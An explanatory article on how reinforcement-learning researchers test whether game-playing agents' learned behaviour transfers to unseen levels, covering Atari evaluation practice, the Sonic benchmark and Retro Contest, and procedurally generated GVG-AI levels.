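# Testing whether AI agents' learned behaviour transfers to new situations: benchmarks and methods

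## What it takes to show that a learned behaviour transfers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. An agent can become very good in the situations it practised in and then fail in others that look almost the same to a person. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks, which are standard tasks with standard scoring rules, to measure how far a learned behaviour carries over to new situations.

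An agent learns in steps. At each step, the environment (a video game, a simulator or a robot's physical surroundings, for example) supplies an observation, the agent picks an action, and the environment responds with a number called the reward. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) points out that nobody tells the agent which action would have been best. The agent's policy, nowadays usually a neural network, is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a fresh start to a natural end such as the loss of the last life, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Training changes the policy to increase the return.

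A level is one specific instance of an environment, such as one map of a game. People design some levels by hand. Others come from procedural generation, in which a piece of software called a generator can make an almost unlimited number of levels. The generator starts from a number, the level seed, and always builds the same level from the same seed. The level seed is separate from the random seed of a training run, which sets things like the network's starting weights, so two runs with different random seeds may train on identical levels.

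The learning algorithms PPO and Rainbow serve as baselines in much of this work. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between playing using the current policy and updating that policy on the new experience, and limits how far each round of updates can move it. Rainbow, by Hessel and colleagues, estimates how much reward each possible action will lead to. It combines six earlier improvements to DQN, the first algorithm to learn many Atari games from the screen image.

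### Scoring agents on the games they trained on

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, presented software that turns games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, into reinforcement-learning tasks. It became the field's most common test bed. They applied a rule that was standard elsewhere in machine learning, against testing a system on the data it learned from, to the design of their algorithms, which they tuned on five games and then ran on 50 others. On each of those 50 games, the agent trained for 5,000 episodes and was then scored on 500 more with learning switched off. Each policy was therefore tested on the same game it had trained on, even though that game had not been used to tune the algorithm.

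This split exposed one method that its designers had fitted too closely to the five tuning games. The method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on those games and much worse on the rest. But later researchers applied the split inconsistently, and they still scored each policy on the game it had trained on. Hessel and colleagues trained and scored Rainbow on the same 57 games. For PPO, Schulman and colleagues reported the average reward over the last 100 episodes of training on each of 49 games, with no separate test.

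Researchers had reasons for testing agents on the same games they were trained on. They wanted to compare learning algorithms, which only required seeing which one got furthest on a given game. The games also differed so much that nobody could expect a policy trained on one to play another. And in the older theory, "generalisation" meant only acting well in unfamiliar states of the same environment. Still, by 2018 the practice had drawn sharp criticism. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Gotta Learn Fast* that research in the field tends to "train on the test set".

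A high score on the training game has at least two possible explanations. The agent may have learned to play, or it may have memorised a list of button presses that happens to work. The Atari console had no source of randomness. The original emulator started each game in the same state and gave the same outcome for the same actions, so a memorised list can succeed every time.

Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, showed how well a program can score by memorising. Their program, the Brute, keeps a tree of everything it has tried and follows the best branch, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. They compared it with DQN on five games, first in the ordinary deterministic emulator and then with "sticky actions". With sticky actions, the emulator has a 0.25 probability at each step of repeating the previous action instead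 of taking the new one. The scores below are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

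In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in the deterministic emulator, so a reader who saw only those scores would have ranked it as the better player. Adding a little randomness removed nearly all of the Brute's score but barely changed DQN's.

DQN's results with sticky actions show that its policy responds to the screen, since the score of a fixed list of actions would have collapsed as the Brute's did. They don't establish that DQN learned the games, because a policy can respond to the screen and still work only on screens very close to those it has seen thousands of times. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) argues that added randomness therefore treats the problem only superficially, because the agent still encounters nearly identical states.

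Later evidence supports them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on altered versions of the Atari games they had trained on. The agents had trained with sticky actions, and the games were altered by overwriting values in the console's memory. Most of the alterations make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. One stops the cars in Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road. Another freezes the opponent's paddle in Pong whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This matters because the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and earlier work had found that agents use the paddle's position to judge the ball's height.

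The most robust of the agents that learned from raw pixels lost more than half its score, measured above random play, in 10 of 15 altered games. More than 120 people each played one game and its altered version, and on average people improved in 13 of the 15. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because people had a quarter of an hour to learn the altered game while the agents' policies stayed frozen. But an agent that knows how to cross a road should not need to learn anything new when the cars are stopped, and the failure could not have been predicted from the scores on the unaltered games.

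### Training levels, held-out levels and the gap between them

The remedy is to divide the levels into training levels, which the agent may learn from, and held-out levels, which it must not encounter until the test.

Researchers must also decide whether the agent may keep learning on the held-out levels. A zero-shot test allows no further training. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) keep the network's parameters fixed while the agent plays the test levels. A few-shot test allows further training, but only for a fixed amount of play on each held-out level. The limit is needed because, with unlimited practice, an agent that had learned nothing useful beforehand could learn each new level from scratch.

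An agent tested "zero-shot" may still adapt within an episode. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), whose definitions much of the field now uses, allows a policy to remember what has happened since the episode began. Such a policy may detect in the first seconds that the floor is slippery and walk differently from then on. It may not carry what it learns from one test episode to the next.

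The usual summary of such an experiment is the generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = average return on training levels − average return on held-out levels

Take an invented game in which finishing a level pays 10 points and failing pays nothing. Agent A finishes 95 of its 100 training levels and 60 of 100 held-out ones. Its average returns are 9.5 and 6.0, and its gap is 3.5 points. Agent B finishes 70 training levels and 65 held-out ones, for averages of 7.0 and 6.5 and a gap of 0.5. Under the Atari practice only the first number of each pair would exist, and A would win easily. On levels that neither has seen, B is slightly better. (The gap needs the held-out score beside it, since an agent that acts at random also has a gap of about zero.)

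### A level as a context

The word "levels" suits games but is awkward for robots, cars or patients. Kirk and colleagues cover all of these with one formal object, the contextual Markov decision process, which they adapt from earlier work. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a single environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and rules for how each action changes the state, what the reward is and where episodes start. The contextual version adds a context, *c*, which may affect the starting state, the effects of actions, the rewards and what the agent observes, but not the set of available actions. Choosing a value of *c* gives an ordinary single environment, and *c* stays fixed until the episode ends.

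In a game with generated levels, the context is the level seed. In other cases it is a list of parameters, such as gravity, the weight of a payload, the placement of walls and the lighting, which Biedenkapp (2026) mentions in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*. Both fit the same definition, but a researcher can raise or lower a parameter such as gravity by itself and cannot do this with a seed. This difference matters a good deal when designing tests. Chance events during play, such as sticky actions, stay random on every level and are not part of the context.

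A transfer problem then has a short definition. Take a contextual process, choose one set of contexts for training and another for the test, and fix how much experience the agent may gather from the first set. The aim is a policy with the highest possible expected return over the second:

expected return over a set of contexts = average, over the contexts *c* in the set, of the policy's expected return in *c*

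The average gives more weight to more likely contexts. The generalisation gap is the average for the training set minus the average for the test set. The Atari practice is the special case in which both sets contain the same single context, so the gap is zero whatever the agent has learned.

Kirk and colleagues also apply the definition to medicine, driving and robotics. For a system that recommends treatments, each patient is a context, because patients react differently to the same drug. For a self-driving car, the context includes the city, the weather, the road surface and the destination. When engineers train a policy in a simulator and then run it on a real robot, all the training contexts are simulated and all the test contexts are real.

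A problem can meet the definition of transfer and still have no solution. In a toy example from Biedenkapp, two contexts look identical and the agent has two actions. The first action earns a reward of 1 in one context and 0 in the other, and the second action does the reverse. If the contexts are equally common, an agent that cannot tell them apart and gets a single try will average one half, however long it trains. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point in general terms. They say that without some assumption about what the training and test contexts share, one can always construct cases in which transfer is impossible, and a method that improves transfer in one setting may harm it in another. A claim that an agent generalises is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the contexts involved, and a failed test is hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent had any way to tell which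 context it was in.

*Before We Adapt* (2026), a study of agents that learn a predictive model of their environment, says that most work on zero-shot generalisation still uses this framework. Its weak point is that it requires the context to stay fixed for a whole episode. Biedenkapp objects that a real robot may step from pavement onto grass halfway through a delivery, and that its own actions drain its battery. The objection is fair, but it matters little for benchmarks made of separate levels, because each level stays fixed while the agent plays it.

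### New levels of a familiar kind and levels of a new kind

Two experimenters can both report results "on unseen levels" and mean different things. Suppose the first uses a generator to build 1,000 levels, trains on a random 500 and tests on the rest. No test level is identical to a training level, but both sets come from the same distribution, so any test level could just as easily have been in the training set. The second experimenter also trains on the generator's levels, but tests on levels from a different distribution, such as ones a human designer drew or ones with ice in place of grass.

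Success in the first experiment rules out memorisation of the particular levels, which the Atari practice could not do, but it doesn't show how the policy copes with ice. Kirk and colleagues recommend holding out levels in this way as the normal standard for all of reinforcement learning. But they consider it a weak test when the agent has trained on practically everything the generator can produce, because success then shows little more than that the agent didn't memorise the levels.

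When the context is a list of numbers, interpolation means testing within the range of the training values, and extrapolation means testing outside it. If a robot trains with payloads of 1, 2, 4 and 5 kilograms, a test at 3 kilograms is interpolation and a test at 8 is extrapolation. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), which studies agents whose environments can change abruptly, follows Kirk and colleagues in using separate sets of contexts for training, for tests within the training distribution and for tests outside it. The policy is not updated during either test. Separate test sets are useful because a single average over 3-kilogram and 8-kilogram payloads could look acceptable even if the robot dropped every 8-kilogram payload.

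### Writing the claim down

All of this suggests that an evaluation should begin before any agent plays a level, with a written statement of the transfer that the test is supposed to show. Four entries will do:

1. What may change between training and test, and what stays fixed. This includes whether the agent can observe the change.
2. How far it may change: the set of training contexts, the set of test contexts, and whether the two come from the same distribution.
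3. How much practice the agent may have, both on the training levels and on the held-out ones.
4. What counts as success: the measure, the threshold and the number of episodes.

The fourth entry needs care because the return does not always measure what one cares about. If the goal is to reach an exit, for example, the claim should be about reaching the exit. Machado and colleagues note that in some Atari games an agent can raise its score by circling forever through small rewards while ignoring what a human player would take to be the point of the game.

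In an invented example, a company trains a delivery robot in simulation and wants to say that it can work in buildings it has not seen. The written claim might read: "The floor plan and the weight of the parcel may change; the robot, the lighting and the task stay the same. The robot sees the corridor through its camera but gets no reading of the weight. It trains for 50 million steps on 500 generated floor plans with parcels of 1 to 5 kilograms. The test runs one episode on each of 1,000 floor plans built by the same generator from other seeds, with parcels in the same weight range. The robot gets no training on the test plans. It succeeds if it delivers the parcel within two minutes in at least 90 per cent of the episodes."

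Suppose the robot delivers 96 per cent of parcels on the training plans and 91 per cent on the test plans. The claim holds, with a gap of five percentage points. The robot can in principle cope with the hidden weight, because a policy with memory can infer it from how the robot responds in the first metres, and the zero-shot rule permits that. If somebody then loads 8 kilograms and the success rate falls to 55 per cent, the claim still holds, because it never covered 8 kilograms. But the company may not advertise the robot for heavy parcels, since that would be a second claim and would need its own test set. Dim corridors would need a third claim and test set. If the robot were allowed 20 practice runs in each new building before scoring began, 91 per cent would be a few-shot result. A customer who wants the robot to work on its first morning should value that result much less.

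Suppose instead that the first test gives 86 per cent. The engineers change the network, train again, run the same 1,000 plans and get 91. The second score is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the engineers used the test plans to choose the new network, even though the robot never trained on them. To avoid this problem, Bellemare and colleagues proposed in 2012 that an agent should ideally face the test games only once, with no changes to the algorithm afterwards. Engineers who have a level generator can draw 1,000 fresh seeds for a new test, but those with only a few dozen human-made levels may have no unused ones left.

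Four lines of work from 2018 to 2020 ran such tests. They differ mainly in which levels they use for training and testing, and in how much practice they allow on the held-out levels. The Sonic benchmark of Nichol and colleagues holds out existing levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games and allows a fixed amount of practice on each. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) trains agents on generated levels of simple arcade games and tests them on levels designed by people. With CoinRun, a single platform game, and then Procgen, a suite of 16 games, Cobbe and colleagues vary the number of generated training levels to measure how many an agent needs to cope with new ones. In *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019), the agent must climb a three-dimensional tower, and the test holds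 out a whole visual style as well as layouts.

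## Holding out existing levels and allowing practice: the Sonic benchmark

Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a benchmark on which experience of some tasks could plausibly help with others. The levels of one console game suit this better than a set of different Atari games, because the physics and controls stay the same while the layout changes. The team chose *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a series of platform games in which the player runs and jumps through each level, mostly from left to right.

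The benchmark runs its games in Gym Retro, software OpenAI built to turn old console games into reinforcement-learning environments. Each game comes with saved states that fix where an episode starts, a file that locates values such as the score in the console's memory, and a scenario that defines the reward and the end of an episode. OpenAI soon extended the collection to more than 1,000 games. In *Gym Retro* (2018), the company described transfer between levels of one game as easier than transfer between different games. The Farama Foundation, which maintains reinforcement-learning software, later continued the project as stable-retro, and its *Release Notes* list additions such as a Sega Saturn emulator.

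### Which levels the benchmark holds out

A Sonic game consists of zones, and most zones have two or three acts. Acts in the same zone tend to share textures and objects but have different layouts. The benchmark treats each act as one level and contains 58 levels from *Sonic the Hedgehog*, *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*. Nichol and colleagues left out acts that contain only a boss fight and acts that did not work with their reward function.

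The test set contains one randomly chosen act from each of 11 zones, which were themselves picked at random from the zones with more than one act. The remaining 47 levels are for training. For example, Act 2 of Green Hill Zone is a test level, while Acts 1 and 3 are training levels. A good test score is therefore evidence that an agent can cope with new layouts built from mostly familiar parts, but not that it can cope with zones that look different from everything in training.

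### How an agent plays and what it earns

The agent sees the colour image on the screen and chooses which buttons to press. The game runs at about 60 frames a second, and each choice normally applies for four frames, so one timestep lasts about a fifteenth of a second. In the benchmark's version of sticky actions, called "sticky frame skip", a new action has a 0.25 probability of starting one frame late, in which case the previous action continues for that frame.

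An episode ends when the agent reaches a set horizontal position near the end of the level, loses a life, or has played for 4,500 timesteps, which is about five minutes. The next episode starts from the beginning of the level. The agent earns reward in proportion to its horizontal progress, scaled so that covering the whole distance is worth 9,000 points on every level, however long. Finishing also earns a bonus of up to 1,000 points for speed:

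return for a finished level = 9,000 + 1,000 × (1 − *t* / 4,500)

Here *t* is the number of timesteps the agent took. An agent that finishes in 1,800 timesteps, or two minutes, gets 9,600 points. One that dies halfway along the level gets 4,500.

Agents earn reward for moving right and lose it for moving left, which makes some levels deceptive. In Act 2 of Labyrinth Zone, the player must turn back early on, and an average player takes 20 to 30 seconds to get past the point where the detour began. Nichol and colleagues changed the training reward for their own PPO and Rainbow agents so that the agents earned reward only for getting further right than before in the episode and lost none for backtracking. This raised performance considerably, although the agents still had to discover when to turn back.

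The reward also has loopholes. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), which announced a public competition based on the benchmark, showed a PPO agent that had found a way to slip through a level's walls and keep moving right.

### Why the score measures speed of adaptation

An algorithm may use the training levels as much or as little as its designers like. It then plays each test level for 1 million timesteps, about 18 hours of game time, and may keep learning as it plays. It may not use what it learns on one test level when playing another. Nichol and colleagues wanted a test that was easier than a zero-shot one but harder than one with unlimited practice. They chose 1 million timesteps because existing algorithms could make some progress in that time.

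The score for a level is the average return over all episodes in the million timesteps, including the first. The benchmark score is the mean of the 11 level scores.

Suppose two agents each play 400 episodes on a test level. Agent A scores 1,000 in each of its first 300 episodes and 6,000 in each of the last 100. Agent B scores 1,000 in each of its first 100 episodes and 4,000 in each of the other 300.

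Agent A: (300 × 1,000 + 100 × 6,000) / 400 = 2,250

Agent B: (100 × 1,000 + 300 × 4,000) / 400 = 3,250

Agent A is much the better player by the end and would be the better choice for playing the level from then on. But Agent B wins by 1,000 points because it became useful sooner, which is what we would expect earlier experience to help with.

The average further penalizes slow learners because it weights every episode equally, regardless of length. An agent that dies after 500 timesteps plays five episodes in the time one good run of 2,500 timesteps takes. Short, bad attempts early in practice can therefore outnumber the long, good ones that follow.

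### What the baselines scored

Nichol and colleagues tested three methods that don't use the training levels: PPO, Rainbow and a script called JERK. They also tested PPO and Rainbow with joint training, in which one network learns to play all 47 training levels. That network is then trained further, or fine-tuned, on each test level separately.

| Player | Experience before the test | Benchmark score | Score at the end of practice |
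|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| JERK | None | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Rainbow | None | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Rainbow, jointly trained | 47 training levels | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| PPO, jointly trained | 47 training levels | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| People | Two hours on training levels | 7,438 | Not reported |

The two Rainbow agents illustrate the difference between speed and final skill. They ended practice with practically the same score, so the jointly trained agent's advantage came entirely from doing better earlier. That advantage is uncertain because it was 220 points, and the reported margins of error were about 100 points for one agent and 170 for the other.

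PPO gained far more from joint training, which more than doubled its overall score and improved its results on 10 of the 11 test levels. In Green Hill Zone, its score rose from 2,478 to 8,769, close to a perfect run. On the remaining level, in Star Light Zone, its score fell from 2,134 to 1,445, so experience of other levels can also hurt performance.

The human score comes from four people who played each test level for an hour. They scored more than twice as much as the best algorithm with about an eighteenth of its practice time. The comparison shows how far the algorithms were from playing well. But because people already know that spikes are dangerous and that a spring will throw them upwards, it can't show how much the players gained from their two hours on the training levels.

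### JERK, a script that never looks at the screen

JERK stands for "Just Enough Retained Knowledge". It contains no neural network and ignores the image entirely, using only the reward. In an exploratory episode, it works as follows:

1. It runs right for 100 timesteps, jumping at random moments.
2. If its total reward has not risen during that stretch, it runs left for 70 timesteps, jumping periodically, and then tries going right again.
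3. When the episode ends, it finds the moment at which the total reward was highest and stores the button presses up to that moment.

In other episodes, JERK replays the stored sequence with the best average result. The probability of a replay starts at 0.25 and rises steadily until, three-quarters of the way through the practice period, every episode is a replay. The sticky frame skip makes the same button presses turn out differently each time, so JERK updates a sequence's average after each replay.

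This script beat ordinary PPO on seven of the 11 test levels. On three of those levels, in the Hydrocity, Metropolis and Star Light Zones, it also beat Rainbow and both jointly trained agents. Nichol and colleagues attributed the script's advantage over PPO to its perfect memory and to a way of exploring that they designed for Sonic.

JERK's result shows that a score of 1,900 on this benchmark is possible without any perception, let alone transfer. The Brute, the program that memorised Atari games, lost almost all of its score once the emulator added sticky actions. JERK still did well despite the sticky frame skip, probably because a one-frame delay rarely ruins a run and because the script keeps only sequences that have worked repeatedly. Without JERK in the table, a reader might have taken PPO's 1,489 as evidence that PPO had learned something about playing Sonic from the screen. A simple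 script like this is a useful baseline for any benchmark, because there is little reason to credit a learning agent with the skill being tested if it scores below the script.

### What joint training transferred

For joint PPO, Nichol and colleagues ran 188 copies of the game in parallel, four for each training level, and averaged the gradients from all the copies at each update. Training took hundreds of millions of timesteps to converge, and they measured the network's performance on the test levels at various points along the way.

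After about 50 million timesteps, the network kept improving on the training levels, but its results after fine-tuning on the test levels did not. Nichol and colleagues interpreted this as the start of overfitting, when the network learns details specific to the training levels. The zero-shot scores barely rose after the first few million timesteps.

Joint training gave PPO a much better starting point for learning a new level, but little ability to play one without practice. A zero-shot test alone would have missed most of this benefit. Even on its training levels, the network averaged only 5,084 out of a possible 10,000 points at the end of training, with near-perfect scores on some levels and fewer than 1,500 points on others. Part of its weakness on new levels may therefore reflect weak play in general.

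Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, later used the same 47 training and 11 test levels to find out what such agents respond to. They mapped the parts of the image that most influenced the agent's actions, and the maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, clouds and background textures. An agent that repeats nearly the same run reaches a given obstacle at about the same time, so it can use the timer to decide when to jump, but that timing doesn't carry over to a new level.

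Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer. It still reached a training reward of 5,000. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle, the test scores of two network designs rose from 1,052 to 1,141 and from 1,130 to 1,250. These gains of roughly 10 per cent exceed the standard deviation between runs, which was 40 points. The timer was evidently a distraction, but scores remained very low without it, so it explains only a small part of the failure on new levels.

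### The Retro Contest

OpenAI opened the benchmark to outside competitors in April 2018. Entrants could train on any games or data they liked, and their agents then had the usual 1 million timesteps on each hidden level. Of the 923 teams that registered, 229 submitted an agent, according to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018).

During the two-month contest, a public leaderboard ranked agents on five levels that OpenAI had made quickly with a level editor. Teams made about 20 submissions on average and received a score and a video after each one, so they had many chances to tune their agents to those levels. For the final, OpenAI therefore commissioned 11 new levels from skilled designers and ran the latest agents of the top ten entrants three times on each. The ranking changed only slightly, which suggests that tuning to the leaderboard levels had not determined the order.

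| Entry | Final score |
|---|---|
| Dharmaraja | 4,692 |
| mistake | 4,446 |
| aborg | 4,430 |
| OpenAI's jointly trained PPO | 4,070 |
| OpenAI's jointly trained Rainbow | 3,843 |
| OpenAI's Rainbow without joint training | 3,498 |

Two months of work by hundreds of people improved on OpenAI's best baseline by 15 per cent. These scores are not comparable with those in the earlier table, because the levels are different. The winning team, Dharmaraja, used joint PPO with colour images, a few more button combinations and an extra reward for reaching screens the agent had not seen before. The third-placed entrant, aborg, also used joint PPO, added training levels from Sonic games for other consoles and adjusted the learning rate to stabilise early fine-tuning.

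OpenAI took it as a good sign that the best entries were general learning methods and not tricks specific to Sonic. This eases the worry that JERK raises. The second-placed entry poses a different problem, because it did well in a contest about transfer without transferring anything. It was a tuned version of Rainbow that learned every test level from scratch, and its team had found that joint training made it worse.

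The benchmark score combines what an agent carries over from the training levels with how fast its algorithm learns in general. Separating the two requires running the same algorithm with and without the training levels, as Nichol and colleagues did. By that comparison, joint training added 345 points to Rainbow's score on the contest levels.

### Too few levels to measure progress

The best-known criticism of the benchmark came from OpenAI itself. In their paper on Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues, two of whom had helped to create the Sonic benchmark, wrote that agents had struggled to generalise from the few available training levels and that "progress was hard to measure". If nearly every method fails for lack of training levels, it is hard to tell from the scores which method is better. In earlier work on CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues had found that agents need far more training levels to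 generalise well than previous studies of transfer had used, and a level generator can supply thousands.

The test set is also small, with only 11 levels, so a single level can change which algorithm ranks higher. In the original results, jointly trained PPO leads jointly trained Rainbow by 159 points. Without the one level from Green Hill Zone, Rainbow leads, averaging 2,655 over the other ten levels to PPO's 2,564. The original ranking is therefore weak evidence about how the two algorithms would compare on Sonic levels in general.

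Nichol and colleagues had listed other possible problems themselves. Exploration methods that work in Sonic may not work elsewhere. Mastering a level also involves some memorisation, so an algorithm that memorises quickly could do well on the benchmark and still be poor at other tasks.

### What speaks for human-made levels and practice

Human designers include features in levels that a simple generator would not produce. In one Sonic zone, for example, the player jumps on a lever to throw an object into the air, then must wait for it to land on the other end and launch Sonic over an obstacle. A generator can only combine the elements its programmers gave it, and an agent may learn patterns specific to the generator as well as the game. Kirk and colleagues argue that relying purely on procedural generation is a poor way to design benchmarks. They also recommend more work on agents that adapt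 quickly during use. A benchmark can measure this ability only if it allows some adaptation.

Later experiments support combining joint training with practice. In *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) trained PPO jointly on up to 10,000 CoinRun levels, then fine-tuned it for 2 million timesteps on each of 20 held-out levels. The fine-tuned agent learned faster and reached a higher final score than PPO trained from scratch. It also beat Reptile, a more complicated method that trains a network specifically to be easy to adapt. Nichol and colleagues had also found that a version of Reptile did worse than plain joint training on Sonic.

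The benefit of pretraining depends on how much the tasks share. When Mandi and colleagues trained agents on up to ten Atari games and then fine-tuned them on five others, training from scratch worked about as well. This fits the original reason for building the Sonic benchmark from levels of similar games.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent on randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles and tested it on 74 hand-designed levels, zero-shot and with fine-tuning. In one of these levels, a car must first back away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap, much as Sonic must sometimes run left. An agent trained from scratch on that level with PPO never reached the goal in 1 billion timesteps. The agent trained on the generated puzzles reached it in about 5 per cent of zero-shot attempts, and reliably after a little fine-tuning.

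Matthews and colleagues stress that such a result was rare, occurring on only two of the 74 levels. More often, the fine-tuned agent learned faster than one trained from scratch, and on at least one level it learned more slowly. But a zero-shot test alone would have recorded the car level as a near-total failure, even though the agent already had almost everything it needed to solve it.

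## Generating levels and testing on human-designed ones: the experiments of Justesen and colleagues

The Sonic benchmark has only 47 training levels, because people had to design each one. Justesen and colleagues avoided this limit by generating a new level for every training episode. They tested their agents on both newly generated and human-designed levels, and in one game the two tests gave opposite results.

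### Four arcade games and their generators

The experiments use the General Video Game AI framework (GVG-AI), a collection of more than 160 simple two-dimensional games. It stores each level as a grid of characters, one for each object, so a program can easily write a new one. The agent sees the pixels on the screen and receives a reward when the score changes. Justesen and colleagues chose four games, each with five human-designed levels:

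- In Zelda, the player must pick up a key and leave through a door. Enemies can kill the player, who can also kill them with a sword for extra points.
- In Frogs, the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top of the screen.
- In Boulderdash, the player collects at least ten gems and then leaves through a door, avoiding enemies and falling boulders.
- In Solarfox, the player never stops moving and must collect every gem without hitting the border or a bullet.

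The team wrote what game developers call a constructive generator for each game. Such a generator follows fixed rules and finishes in a fixed time, without searching for better levels, as two members of the team explain in a later review, *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (Risi and Togelius, 2019). The generator for Zelda works in five steps:

1. It carves out a maze with Prim's algorithm, which starts from one cell and keeps connecting neighbouring cells until the maze includes them all.
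2. It removes some of the walls at random.
3. It puts the player on a random empty tile.
4. It puts the key and the door at random places far from the player.
5. It adds enemies, also far from the player.

The maze connects all its cells, so there is always a route to the key and the door, and nobody has to check each level before using it.

Each level generator has a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. Higher settings add enemies or items to collect and make the layout harder to navigate. In Frogs and Boulderdash, they also enlarge the area the player can move in. Each generator can make roughly 10^8 different levels at low difficulty and 10^24 at high difficulty, so an agent has little chance of memorising individual levels.

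### Progressive PCG

PCG stands for procedural content generation, the games industry's name for procedural generation. An agent that starts on hard levels may never win, which leaves it with little to learn from. Justesen and colleagues therefore introduced Progressive PCG, which starts at difficulty 0, raises the difficulty by 0.01 after every win and lowers it by 0.01 after every loss.

This rule also determines how hard the levels eventually become. If the agent wins a fraction *p* of its episodes, then

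average change in difficulty per episode = 0.01 × *p* − 0.01 × (1 − *p*) = 0.01 × (2*p* − 1)

The difficulty rises when the agent wins more than half its episodes and falls when it wins fewer. It therefore tends to settle where the agent wins about half the time, unless it reaches 1 first. An agent that cannot win half its episodes at difficulty 0.2 will stay near 0.2 and rarely encounter a hard level.

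### Training on human-designed levels

All the agents learned with A2C, an algorithm that trains one network both to choose actions and to estimate future reward. In Zelda, the team compared four kinds of training: on one human-designed level, on four human-designed levels, on generated levels of fixed difficulty, and with Progressive PCG. Because computing power was limited, they used only Progressive PCG and training at a fixed difficulty of 1 in the other games.

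The tests were zero-shot and used 30 generated levels of difficulty 0.5, another 30 of difficulty 1, and the five human-designed levels. The team normally repeated each kind of training four times and ran each agent for 30 episodes per test, so most scores are averages over 120 episodes. The table gives the Zelda scores after 60 million timesteps of training.

| Training levels | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Generated, difficulty 1 |
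|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Level 0 | 6.97 | −0.45 | −0.53 | 0.07 | −0.58 | 0.51 |
| Level 4 | −0.51 | 0.99 | 0.04 | −0.35 | 5.93 | 0.07 |
| Levels 0 to 3 | 6.95 | 7.17 | 7.20 | 8.17 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Generated, difficulty 1 | 2.40 | 1.37 | 1.49 | 2.88 | −0.62 | 3.56 |
| Progressive PCG | 2.67 | 3.35 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.96 | 4.28 |
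| Maximum possible | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 6.87 |

The agent trained on level 0 scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level but did worse than random play on three of the other four human-designed levels. Cobbe and colleagues later found a similar failure in Procgen, where agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels learned almost nothing that helped them when the levels came in random order.

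More surprisingly, on level 4 the agent trained on the other four human-designed levels scored 1.91, about twice as much as the Progressive PCG agent, which had trained on a practically endless supply of generated levels. This is only one test level, and 1.91 is still a poor score, but the result suggests that training on a few levels that resemble the test level may help more than training on a great many that differ from it.

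### Results in the four games

The next table compares the two ways of training on generated levels in all four games. Scores on the human-designed levels are averages over all five. Training lasted 100 million timesteps in Zelda, 60 million in Boulderdash and 40 million in the other two games.

| Game | Test levels | Random play | Fixed difficulty 1 | Progressive PCG | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
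| Zelda | Generated, difficulty 1 | 0.22 | 4.38 | 4.51 | 6.87 |
| Zelda | Human-designed | 0.09 | 1.39 | 2.41 | 8.40 |
| Frogs | Generated, difficulty 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Frogs | Human-designed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Solarfox | Generated, difficulty 1 | −4.55 | 32.43 | 21.40 | 51.83 |
| Solarfox | Human-designed | −2.51 | 28.39 | 17.30 | 46.00 |
| Boulderdash | Generated, difficulty 1 | 3.71 | 8.32 | 4.86 | 29.80 |
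| Boulderdash | Human-designed | 2.05 | 6.97 | 1.77 | 50.00 |

In Zelda, the agent trained with Progressive PCG earned 66 per cent of the maximum score on hard generated levels and 29 per cent on human-designed ones. It also learned faster than the agent trained at fixed difficulty, scoring 4.28 on the generated levels after 60 million timesteps, while the other agent took 100 million to reach 4.38. Replays show that the agent fought enemies reliably but only sometimes collected the key and left through the door, so an agent can earn a fair score in this game without being able to finish a level.

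Frogs shows the largest gap between results on generated and human-designed levels. A win is worth one point, so average scores are also win rates. Training at difficulty 1 taught the agent nothing because it never made any initial progress. With Progressive PCG, the agent won 81 per cent of episodes on generated levels at difficulty 0.5 and 57 per cent at difficulty 1, but none on the five human-designed levels.

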